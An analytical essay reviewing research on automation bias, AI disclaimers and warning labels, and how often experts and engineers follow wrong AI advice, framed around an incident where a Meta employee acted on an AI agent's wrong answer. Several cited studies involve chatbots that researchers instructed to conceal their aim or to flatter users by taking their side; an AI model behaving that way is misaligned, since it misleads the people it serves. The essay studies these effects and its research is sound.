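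The case for a true commission error would be far stronger if the asker went ahead despite contrary information of the kind in Skitka's definition, such as a warning on the screen, a line in the documentation that contradicted the agent, or an objection from someone in the thread. Even then, the asker might have dismissed the same warning if a colleague had given the answer. If the asker did run a test and it found no problem, a failure to check can't explain the mistake, and the asker was unlucky or chose a poor test.

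Knowing what the asker believed about the stakes would help distinguish a bad estimate of *L* from a bad estimate of *p*. If the asker did not know that the system held sensitive data, and had no reason to know, the bet may have been defensible despite the mistaken belief about the system. An asker who did know, and went ahead because the agent was "usually right", would need a good record of the agent's past answers to justify the bet. Meta could check whether the agent was usually right by looking at its actual error rate on similar questions.

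It would also help to know who the asker thought was responsible for making sure the answer was correct. In Skitka's flight experiment, participants who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for parts of the task made more commission errors. An asker who thought checking was the agent's job would fit that pattern, but one who assumed the invoking engineer had reviewed the answer could reasonably have put *p* lower.

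## Why might an AI label fail to make a reader check?

An AI label identifies a text's author but not how likely the text is to be wrong, and it often includes no instructions. Before checking the text, the reader has to work out that the bot may be wrong about this question, that an error could do harm, and that some available test would catch it. The wording of Meta's footer is unpublished. If it only identified the answer as AI-written, the asker could have read the footer, believed it and still applied the advice.

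*A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001) describes a model of how people process warnings. A person must notice the warning, pay attention long enough to take in the information, understand it, hold beliefs and attitudes that support it, and feel motivated to act before complying. The process can stop at any of these steps. Wogalter et al. (2002) also include the source of the warning and the channel that carries it, which here would be Meta's software and a forum post.

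The model fits a sign with an instruction to wear goggles better than it fits an AI label. A worker without goggles has plainly not followed the sign. An AI label identifies the author but includes no instruction, so even a reader who takes it seriously has to decide what to do.

### Noticing the footer

Someone scanning a post for a command may never reach its footer, but there is little good evidence on whether moving the label would help. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, had 52 people rate short passages of advice that had no disclaimer, a plain or bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. Position made no significant difference to how much people thought the disclaimer had influenced them. But people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, against 3.26 for the top banner, so the question can't have been a good measure of influence.

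A much larger experiment shows that readers can notice a label at the end of a text. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed a news article about universal basic income to 3,861 British adults, drawn at random from the population. For about half of them, the article ended with a sentence attributing it to ChatGPT and a small "AI" icon. Those readers rated its accuracy 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale than the others did, so a fair number must have seen the label. However, the researchers had asked everyone to read carefully, and an engineer with a problem to fix reads differently.

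Repeated warnings also become easier to miss. Habituation is a weakening response to something that recurs, and Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, tracked it for three weeks on people's own phones. They asked 102 university students to download and rank three apps each weekday from an app store the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must refuse, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and knew they could lose course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps.

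At the start, the students turned down 87% of the risky apps. By the end of the three weeks, that figure had fallen to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, but only to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. Some of the decline may have been learning, since the apps were safe and ignoring a warning did no harm. But both groups had that experience, so the gap between them suggests that declining attention also played a part. In a companion experiment with brain scans and eye tracking, attention to warnings partly recovered overnight but still declined over a working week.

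The asker could have overlooked the AI footer without having seen many before. People who get used to ignoring warnings in one setting may also ignore them in a similar one, according to *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (Ebert et al., 2023). *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments in which habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings, and notes that this can happen even when a person can consciously tell the two apart. Engineers see a lot of routine text at the bottom of automated messages, and an AI footer may look just as routine.

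Nobody has reported how often Meta's agents posted on the forum, or whether the footer always looked the same, so it remains a guess that the asker had become habituated to it. A student had to accept or reject each app-store warning to continue, whereas a reader can pass a footer without doing anything, which should make a footer easier to ignore.

If the asker was habituated to AI labels, better wording alone might not have helped. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment in which people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession before its text changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately.

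### Learning something from it

Most participants in experiments on AI labels notice the label, but it often changes nothing. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults chatted with a bot that argued for a government policy. One group saw no label. Another saw a card before the chat and a banner throughout it, both identifying the content as AI-generated. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without the label and by 13.1 points with it.

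Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards. This somewhat overstates how many noticed it, because 29.5% of the people who saw no label also "remembered" one. A likelier reason for the label's lack of effect is that participants already knew they were talking to an AI, as 98% to 99% did in every group.

A third group saw the same label together with the bot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points, and they reported arguing back more in their minds. People in this experiment therefore became more critical when a notice gave them relevant information they lacked. Meta's footer could have had that effect only if it gave the asker new information.

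The experiment differs from the Meta incident because its participants formed opinions while talking to an obvious chatbot, whereas a reader of a forum thread might be unsure who wrote a reply. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) is closer in that respect. The researchers gave 1,601 Americans a written message supporting one of four policies. GPT-4o generated all the messages, but the researchers attributed them to an expert AI model, a human policy expert, or no one.

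With no label, 39% of readers thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. With the AI label, 94.6% believed that an AI had written it, so many readers learned this from the label. Even so, the average change in their support for the policy was within 0.11 points, on a 100-point scale, of the change among readers who saw no label. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.73 to 1.96, which makes a large effect unlikely. Support changed by 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

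This result weakens the idea that a label fails only when readers already know the source. But the researchers had corrected any factual errors in the messages, so a careful reader had none to find. They had also described the model as an expert, which was unlikely to make readers suspicious. And readers lose nothing by agreeing with a bad argument about college athletes' pay.

A reader may also weigh an AI label against other signs of who stands behind a text. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated the quality of the same AI-written advice higher when it carried an "Expert" label than when it had no label. The average ratings differed by 0.47 standard deviations (*d* = 0.47), close to the 0.5 conventionally considered a medium effect. If the agent's reply appeared under the invoking engineer's name, that name may have raised the asker's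 opinion of it by more than the footer lowered it. But a name and a footer on the same post may not work like a single label.

### Believing that the answer may be wrong

There is good evidence that people think less of advice when they believe an AI was involved. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, ran two experiments with 2,280 people in total. Participants read the same answers to patients' questions, but the researchers attributed them to a physician, to an AI chatbot, or to a chatbot whose answers a physician had revised. In the first experiment, people rated the advice less reliable if they thought it came from the chatbot alone (*d* = 0.28). In the second, they were also less willing to follow it (*d* of at least 0.31).

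These differences are real but modest. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a *d* of 0.31 would put about 62% of the people who saw an AI label below the average for those who saw the physician label, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. The other 38% or so would be at least as willing to follow the AI as the average reader was to follow the doctor.

Participants rated chatbot advice revised by a physician no more reliable than advice from the chatbot alone. This is weak evidence against the theory that the asker relaxed because the invoking engineer seemed to have reviewed the reply. It is weak because the participants were imagining themselves as patients hearing from an unnamed doctor, while the asker may have known the engineer and had reasons to rely on that person's judgment.

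Disclosure can also damage trust in a person who used AI. Schilke and Reimann (2025) tested this across a range of work tasks in *The Transparency Dilemma*, which Verdict reports included 13 experiments and more than 5,000 people. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Schilke and Reimann found that the loss was smaller, but did not disappear, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

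At Meta, the invoking engineer was the one who used AI. These results suggest that a label would, if anything, have made the asker trust that engineer's help less. They don't show whether the asker would then have tested the advice, because someone can distrust a colleague's methods without checking the colleague's work.

Lower trust also doesn't help a reader pick out the wrong answers. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two experiments with more than 4,000 participants in which an "AI-generated" label reduced trust in news stories by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether the stories were true or false. A reader who trusts every labeled answer less by the same amount is more cautious but no better at telling which ones are wrong.

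The loss of trust may also be smaller inside a technology company. Wang and colleagues found that the label lowered accuracy ratings less among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, perhaps because the explanation made the technology seem normal. Meta's engineers were presumably already familiar with it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) also points out that an organization that attaches a disclaimer to an AI tool markets the tool too, which may suppress the doubts the disclaimer should raise. Meta was planning to hand much of its daily work to agents, so an employee had some reason to think the company considered the agents' answers good enough to use.

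A disclaimer can even increase a reader's confidence. One respondent in Todkar's small survey said it did so by making the AI seem aware of its limitations. This reaction is understandable, since people often trust an adviser more for admitting what they don't know. But a standard notice appears under good and bad answers alike, so readers are mistaken if they take it as an admission about the answer above it.

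The content of the advice may matter more than its label. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found recommendations from a licensed nurse more credible than those from an AI, but the source mattered less than whether the recommendation seemed intuitive. If the agent proposed the kind of fix the asker already expected, the reply could have looked sound despite the label.

### Lower trust, unchanged decisions

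Some experiments find that labels lower trust and others find that they change nothing, partly because the experiments measure different things. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found both results in the same people. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. A banner stating that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect on any measure. Stronger banners warned that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and one added that this could harm their relationships. People who saw the stronger banners trusted the chatbot less, but they were about as convinced as other participants that they had been in the right, and no more willing to make amends.

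Two of the experiments described above have the same pattern:

| Experiment | Judgment of the text or its source | Opinion or choice afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues: strongest warning compared with no label | Moral trust in the chatbot lower (*d* = −0.16) | Willingness to repair the conflict unchanged (*d* = −0.01) |
| Wang and colleagues: AI label compared with no label | Accuracy 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale | Support for the policy 0.02 points lower, not significant |
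| Reis and colleagues, second experiment: AI compared with physician | Reliability lower (*d* of at least 0.21) | 18.5% saved a link to the service, compared with 19.3% |

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes a study in which readers who learned that an AI had written some advice thought the source less competent but were just as willing to use the advice.

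Labels can affect decisions. The only observed action in the right-hand column is saving a link, which shows curiosity about a service more than willingness to follow its advice. When Reis and colleagues asked people directly about following the advice, the label did affect their answers. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults were less willing to book an appointment with a doctor who used AI for diagnosis (an average rating of 3.16, compared with 3.61 for a doctor whose description did not mention AI). *Persuasion with Large Language Models* also reports an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive under an AI label than under a human one.

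Some of the remaining disagreement comes from what the studies compared. Several that found clearer effects compared AI with a human professional. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, and Ibrahim and colleagues, instead compared a labeled chatbot with an unlabeled one, which people could usually recognize as AI anyway. The right comparison for Meta depends on what the asker would have assumed without the footer. Reading the label should have made the asker somewhat less willing to follow the reply if they would otherwise have thought a colleague wrote it, but should have had almost no effect if they already knew about the agent. The choice of comparison doesn't explain all of the disagreement, though, because Gallegos and colleagues made both comparisons and found no significant effect in either.

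A small loss of trust also changes the decision only for readers who were already close to checking. Suppose an engineer checks any answer that seems less than 80% likely to be right. If a label lowers the engineer's estimate from 95% to 90%, the engineer still doesn't check the answer.

Another reason corresponds to the motivation step in the warning model. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept that a risk exists in general without feeling that it applies to them. A footer that appears under every AI answer makes this easy, because it gives readers no particular reason to suspect the answer they are reading. However, the researchers were explaining why people resist warnings about flattery, and an engineer has less pride at stake in whether a configuration command is correct.

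### Being told to check

A disclaimer can tell readers to check an answer, which a simple label does not do. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested such a disclaimer on both right and wrong answers, so it is more relevant to the asker than the studies of opinion. The experiment gave each of 400 Americans recruited online two logic questions from the law school admission test and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to count by eye. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. For about a quarter of them, the advice ended with a line beginning "Remember to verify this information".

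The disclaimer seems to have helped on the logic questions. When participants initially disagreed with advice that would not have improved their answer, they resisted it 56% of the time with the disclaimer and 44% without it. They also took good advice slightly more often, 71% of the time compared with 66%. Neither change was statistically significant by itself, but a ratio combining the two rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (*p* = .04). On the jars, the disclaimer did not reliably improve that ratio.

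This is the strongest evidence here that a general notice can improve people's decisions, and the notice came at the end of the advice, as Meta's did. The evidence is still not very strong. The researchers made dozens of comparisons, and a few would reach *p* = .04 by chance. Participants saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that its effect may not last once people are used to it. Even while the disclaimer was new, participants whose first answer to a logic question differed from the bad advice switched to that advice 44% of the time.

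A notice that mentions errors but gives no instruction may do less. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomized trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which the standard warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Across the studies in Blanchard and colleagues' review, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of any measure. Notices about the kinds of question a system tends to get wrong looked more promising, but few researchers have tested them.

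None of this directly measures whether a label would lead an engineer to test a command before running it. Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult outside sources, so they could "verify" an answer only by thinking about the question again. The asker could presumably have read the documentation, tried the change somewhere safe or waited for a second opinion. A disclaimer might work better when the reader can do what it recommends, or worse because a real check can take far longer than a second look at a puzzle.

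Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly all the research records whether people relied on an answer, but much less records whether they doubted it or tried to verify it. Field studies of AI tools that organizations provide to employees or customers are rare. A label that has no effect on reliance may have prompted no checks, or checks that missed the error. The asker may likewise have run a test that missed the error.

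## How often do skilled people follow wrong AI advice?

In experiments, skilled people often follow wrong automated advice. The measured rates range from 7% to nearly 100%, partly because the studies count different things. Experience tends to lower the rate, but not to zero. None of the studies below gives the probability that this engineer would err, because none of them tracked engineers who posted a question and then applied an agent's answer on a live system.

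### Students and pilots in flight simulators

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, showed in the laboratory that people make commission errors, which means they do the wrong thing because an automated system advised it. They used the simulated flight task in which students with an automated aid missed more events than students without one. The aid also gave its 40 users six false directives over 100 events. The gauges contradicted all six, and the experimenters had told the students that the gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong.

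The students followed an average of 3.92 of the six false directives, or about 65%. By Skitka's count, 23.1% followed all six and only one student followed none. On average, the students guessed that the aid's directives were right about 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. People can therefore rely on a system too much while underestimating its accuracy. However, the students were busy tracking a moving target with a joystick and monitoring gauges that reset after ten seconds, whereas someone reading a forum post has more time to think.

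Professional pilots did no better in a similar test. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit alert system falsely reported an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of a fire, but virtually all of the pilots shut down the engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

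The pilots knew the right rule but did not apply it. An engineer who agrees that AI answers need testing might likewise use one without testing it. But a possible engine fire leaves pilots little time, and ignoring a real fire could be worse than shutting down a healthy engine. Nothing published suggests that the Meta employee who asked the question was under that kind of pressure.

### Tests on the general public

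In the largest recent experiment, how often people followed wrong AI advice depended heavily on the kind of error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people recruited online to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control where the errors fell. Each screen showed a table from a report, the suggested figure, and the rules a valid figure had to meet.

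Participants corrected 82% of the typing errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category. They corrected 31% of the errors that they could spot only by understanding the rules. One suggestion was correct, but seeing this required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it. The rules were on the screen throughout, so these participants had the information they needed but could not use it well.

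Nobody has published the advice the asker followed, but a wrong answer to a technical question could easily be the type that is hardest to notice. A valid command that opens a file to the wrong people doesn't fail at once, as a misspelled command usually does.

Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. That half made fewer corrections and let more errors through, though the effect was small. Rejecting the agent's answer would likewise have left the asker with a problem still to solve. Participants who had expressed skepticism about AI in an earlier survey caught more errors, but they also changed more figures that were right. A cash bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference.

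Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found higher rates of acceptance. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition and reasoning. They distinguish this from handing over a specific task, as people do with a calculator. In their first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. About two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others. These participants opened the chat on about half the puzzles. When they opened it and the chatbot was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time.

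That figure overstates the chatbot's influence. People without a chatbot solved only 45.8% of the puzzles, so many of those who followed a wrong answer would have reached it on their own. The drop in accuracy is a better measure. Participants with access to a faulty chatbot solved 31.5%, about 14 percentage points less than people working alone, including puzzles on which they never opened the chat. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident in their answers (77.0% compared with 65.3%), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

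In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the others rejected 20.0%. Even with pay and feedback, they followed more than half of the wrong answers. An engineer also has reasons to want a correct answer, but rarely learns within seconds whether one was wrong. In another experiment, a 30-second countdown lowered overall accuracy but did not reliably change how often people followed faulty advice.

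### Doctors given wrong suggestions

The participants in these two studies were not experts in the tasks. Medicine supplies most of the evidence on people who are.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They could use ordinary references and choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

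Those physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for physicians whose recommendations had no inserted errors. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the scores average all six cases, and the errors did harm only where they appeared, the loss on the three affected cases was about twice as large. The physicians given flawed advice scored lower even though they knew it came from an AI and had been taught how to judge it. Because the comparison group received good advice and no group worked without advice, some of the gap may reflect help that the first group missed. The averages also do not show how often physicians accepted a wrong recommendation.

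*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that separates its results by radiologists' experience. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

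| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The figures include no comparison with radiologists working alone, and a rating can be wrong without matching the suggestion.

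Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, did include such a comparison and found far less harm. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with an AI's estimates in view. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. The AI estimates came from a real system, which made substantial errors on about half the images.

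The experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold in 67 of 560 AI-assisted assessments. Of these switches, 29 corrected a wrong answer and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 as an automation bias rate of about 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% found in earlier medical studies. Experts with more years in the field gave the AI's estimates less weight. A ten-second countdown did not make the harmful switches more frequent, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without the countdown.

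The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert had been wrong from the start. A more relevant figure for the asker would be how often experts who were right at first gave way when the AI was wrong. If 140 of the 560 assessments (an invented figure) gave experts the opportunity to make that mistake, the rate would be 27%. The experts might also have changed some answers without any AI, because people do not always give the same estimate twice.

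### Experts doing their own work

Studies may disagree partly because they recruited different kinds of people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared experiments on AI systems that give reasons for their recommendations. Nine found automation bias. The four that did not all used experts whose tasks matched their jobs. Three of the studies that found bias also had experts doing realistic work, but their evidence of bias was much weaker than that of the others.

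Many of the studies with clearer evidence recruited crowd workers, who earn small sums for online tasks and gain by finishing quickly. Some had to judge whether a criminal would reoffend, though they had no knowledge of the subject and no stake in the answer. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the automation bias in the literature could come from participants who had no reason to check the advice properly.

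This comparison is the best evidence that laboratory rates overstate how often wrong advice would be followed by someone like the asker, who had a real problem and would presumably be held responsible for the result. But it covers few studies, and those studies differ in more than expertise. Most of the experiments that found bias asked for predictions about the future, which are harder to check than judgments about the present. The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere, since Dratsch and colleagues found a large effect among radiologists reading mammograms, even though that is their own work.

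### What software engineers do

The evidence on software engineers is less direct because it mostly concerns code that an assistant wrote for them. The best-known early experiment is *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues. Its 47 participants wrote less secure code with an AI assistant than without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. *Lost at C* (2023), by Sandoval and colleagues, found a much smaller effect among 58 student programmers. Both experiments used models that are now several generations old.

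In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey* (2026) of more than 1,100 developers, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% said they always checked it before committing it (saving it to a project's recorded history). Sonar sells code-checking software, so it has a commercial interest in that gap. The gap may also reflect sensible behavior, because a developer with some doubts may check the risky parts and let a trivial edit through. Still, the survey suggests that it is not unusual for an engineer to doubt an AI's answer and use it unchecked.

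*How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) gives a more favorable picture, based on close observation. Developers often followed a "trust but verify" sequence in which they treated the AI's suggestions as drafts, revised them, and often hesitated to trust them without outside confirmation. People may be more careful when researchers are studying them, but the finding counts against assuming that engineers accept whatever an assistant produces.

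*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study in which Gu and colleagues watched 22 professional data analysts verify AI-generated analyses. The analysts first looked at what the tool had done, then checked whether the results made sense when something looked off. A flawed answer that follows a reasonable-looking procedure could pass the first check without prompting the second.

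Surveys and usage data are both limited evidence of whether people check AI advice. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine would have done well on a survey about checking. The share of suggestions that programmers accept is easier to observe, but a programmer may accept a suggestion to test it. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) did not use acceptance to measure trust because acceptance is a behavior, not an attitude.

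*How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) describes a plan to analyze a survey that bears more directly on automation bias. The survey asked 163 software professionals in Finland whether they validate AI-generated code differently from code written by a person. The paper is a registered report, a format in which researchers publish their method before their results.

Even a precise figure for code might not apply to the asker. At many companies, new code goes through automated tests and a colleague's review before it reaches users, so the author's own check is one of several. An engineer who changes a setting on the advice of a forum post may not have those other checks, though an engineer who knows this has more reason to be careful.

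### Asking about what one does not know

Expertise helps people catch errors in subjects they know well, but they tend to ask about less familiar ones. Even a highly skilled person may therefore struggle to judge the answer.

Suppose an engineer can handle 95 of every 100 technical questions that come up at work and posts the other five on a forum. On a test of all 100, the engineer would recognize nearly every wrong answer. But the engineer gets the forum's advice only on the five posted questions, where they may be little better than a novice at recognizing wrong answers.

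Most experiments cannot show this effect because the researchers choose the questions. Rosbach and colleagues gave every pathologist the same 20 images, and their 7% rate includes only people who had already reached the right answer alone. The asker probably had not, since someone who knew the answer would have had little reason to post. So the low rate among the pathologists is weak evidence that the asker was unlikely to make a mistake.

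Research on less specialized staff applies more closely to the asker. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with incorrect AI output more often than others do, and that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify independently. Both findings apply to someone working outside their usual field, who knows less about the subject and may not know where to look for confirmation.

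The argument has limits. Recognizing a wrong answer is often easier than producing the right one. An engineer who has forgotten a command may still see that the suggested one would do something else. People also post questions to save time, confirm a hunch, or find out which team owns a system. And part of an engineer's skill is knowing how to test a change without understanding every detail of it. That skill carries over to unfamiliar systems if the engineer suspects a test is worth running. Without the wording of the question, it is impossible to say how far it lay outside the asker's knowledge.

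### When the assistant is usually right

A reliable assistant makes fewer errors, but each one is harder to catch. This can happen even if the reader reasons correctly, because the same warning sign is less likely to indicate an error when the source has a better record.

Suppose half of an assistant's wrong answers contain something that looks odd to an engineer, such as an unfamiliar command option, and 5% of its right answers look odd too, because the engineer doesn't know everything. If the assistant is wrong 20% of the time, then 10 of every 100 answers are odd and wrong, and 4 are odd and right. An odd answer is therefore wrong about 71% of the time (10 out of 14), and the engineer should look into it. If the assistant is wrong only 1% of the time, 0.5 of every 100 answers are odd and wrong, and about 5 are odd and right. An odd answer is then wrong only about 9% of the time, so the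 engineer could notice the same oddity and reasonably attribute it to a gap in their own knowledge.

Checking the second assistant's answers is also less rewarding because 99 out of 100 are correct, and it is hard to keep looking carefully for such rare errors. Those errors may also be subtler if the assistant's developers have removed the obvious ones.

A more reliable assistant can still leave people better off overall. If an engineer catches half of the first assistant's errors, 10 wrong answers in every 100 get through, compared with only one from the second assistant even if the engineer catches none of its errors. Skitka's students followed most of the aid's false directives, yet as a group they responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students who had no aid. Fewer errors may not help, though, if the one that gets through does far more harm than the others.

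Experiments give mixed evidence on whether a good record lowers vigilance. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before any wrong ones, and then did badly on the wrong ones. Dratsch and colleagues designed that opening run to build credibility, but the results given above do not compare it with a different opening, so it may not have caused the errors. Beck and colleagues made that comparison by starting some participants with three correct suggestions and others with three wrong ones. They found no meaningful difference in how well the two groups judged the next seven. But three suggestions may be too few to create a habit, and an engineer might see hundreds of good answers over several months.

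People rely less on an AI tool after seeing it fail, though perhaps not by enough. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

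Someone who expected the tool to keep performing as it had would have bid up to 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five, a difference of 20 cents. Participants' actual bids differed by 6 cents. They had to write their own instructions for the tool, which gave them a reason to discount what they had watched. They also did not penalize failures on simple diagrams significantly more than failures on complicated ones. The experiment measured willingness to use a tool rather than to believe a wrong answer, but it suggests that an engineer who had seen Meta's agents make a few mistakes, even elementary ones, might have kept using them much as before.

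An AI's past answers are also an uncertain guide to whether its next one will be right. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published the month before the incident, described the abilities of leading AI systems as "jagged" because the systems did well on some difficult tasks and failed at some simpler ones. Anthis and colleagues cite research showing that people who have watched an AI perform one task often cannot predict how it will do on another. If the agent had answered many routine questions correctly, the asker could have known that and still misjudged its chance of being right about this one.

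## Would a colleague's wrong answer have been followed too?

The asker would probably have followed the same answer from a colleague. According to ITPro, the asker had posted the question hoping for advice from colleagues. But a colleague might have been less likely to post that answer, or might have expressed more doubt about it.

Meta raised the comparison itself. Its spokesperson stressed that a human could also give erroneous advice, as Down reported in The Guardian, and The Verge attributed a similar remark to Clayton. Neither remark was about the asker's state of mind, but together with one further premise they make an argument against automation bias:

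1. A colleague could have posted the same wrong answer.
2. The asker would have followed it just as readily.
3. The asker's mistake was therefore to trust advice too easily, whoever gave it.

Hardly anyone would dispute the first premise. The argument depends on the second, for which Meta has published no evidence.

### Bad advice, and readiness to follow it

The published replies to Meta don't address the second premise. The Verge objected that a human might have tested further and made "a more complete judgment call" before sharing the answer. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who builds offensive AI, told Down that an engineer with two years at a company has a sense of "what breaks at 2am" and which systems touch customers. He said an agent lacks this information unless someone puts it in the prompt, and even then it starts to fade.

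Both replies give reasons to expect fewer wrong answers from people, but neither gives a reason to think the asker would have treated a person's wrong answer differently. O'Reilly's point is also limited, because a colleague from another team may know little about the system, and the asker, as a Meta engineer, may have had some of the knowledge the agent lacked.

The quality of the advice still affects what Meta's argument can prove. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of colleagues' answers and 6% of agents' answers are wrong, and that engineers act on 70% of each without checking. For every 1,000 answers from each source, they would act on 14 wrong ones from colleagues and 42 from agents. The agents would cause three times as many mistakes even though the engineers had no bias toward machines.

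Engineers who knew those error rates would have more reason to check the agents' answers. Trusting the agents as much as colleagues would then be a mistake, but a different one from trusting an answer *because* a machine produced it. Nobody has published error rates for Meta's agents or for its employees' forum answers, and the agents may be more accurate on some kinds of question.

### Do people give machines more weight?

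Researchers often measure how far advice moves people by its *weight*. A person makes an estimate, receives advice, and then makes a final estimate:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If someone's estimate moves from 100 to 160 after advice of 200, the weight is 60 / 100, or 0.6. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely.

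*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave the same advice more weight if they believed an algorithm, and not other people, had produced it. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, received the same advice (163 pounds, one pound below the truth), and guessed again. The advice was the average of many earlier guesses, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to other people or to an algorithm that had used those people's guesses. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when they thought it came from the algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people. The gap was similar when people predicted songs' chart positions (37% and 21%) and romantic attraction (38% and 26%).

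An asker who behaved like these participants would have been influenced less by a colleague than by the agent. But the human advisers were anonymous members of the public with no special knowledge of the subject. A colleague who answers a technical question is more like an expert, and in the medical experiments described earlier, people were somewhat less willing to follow advice from an AI than from a physician.

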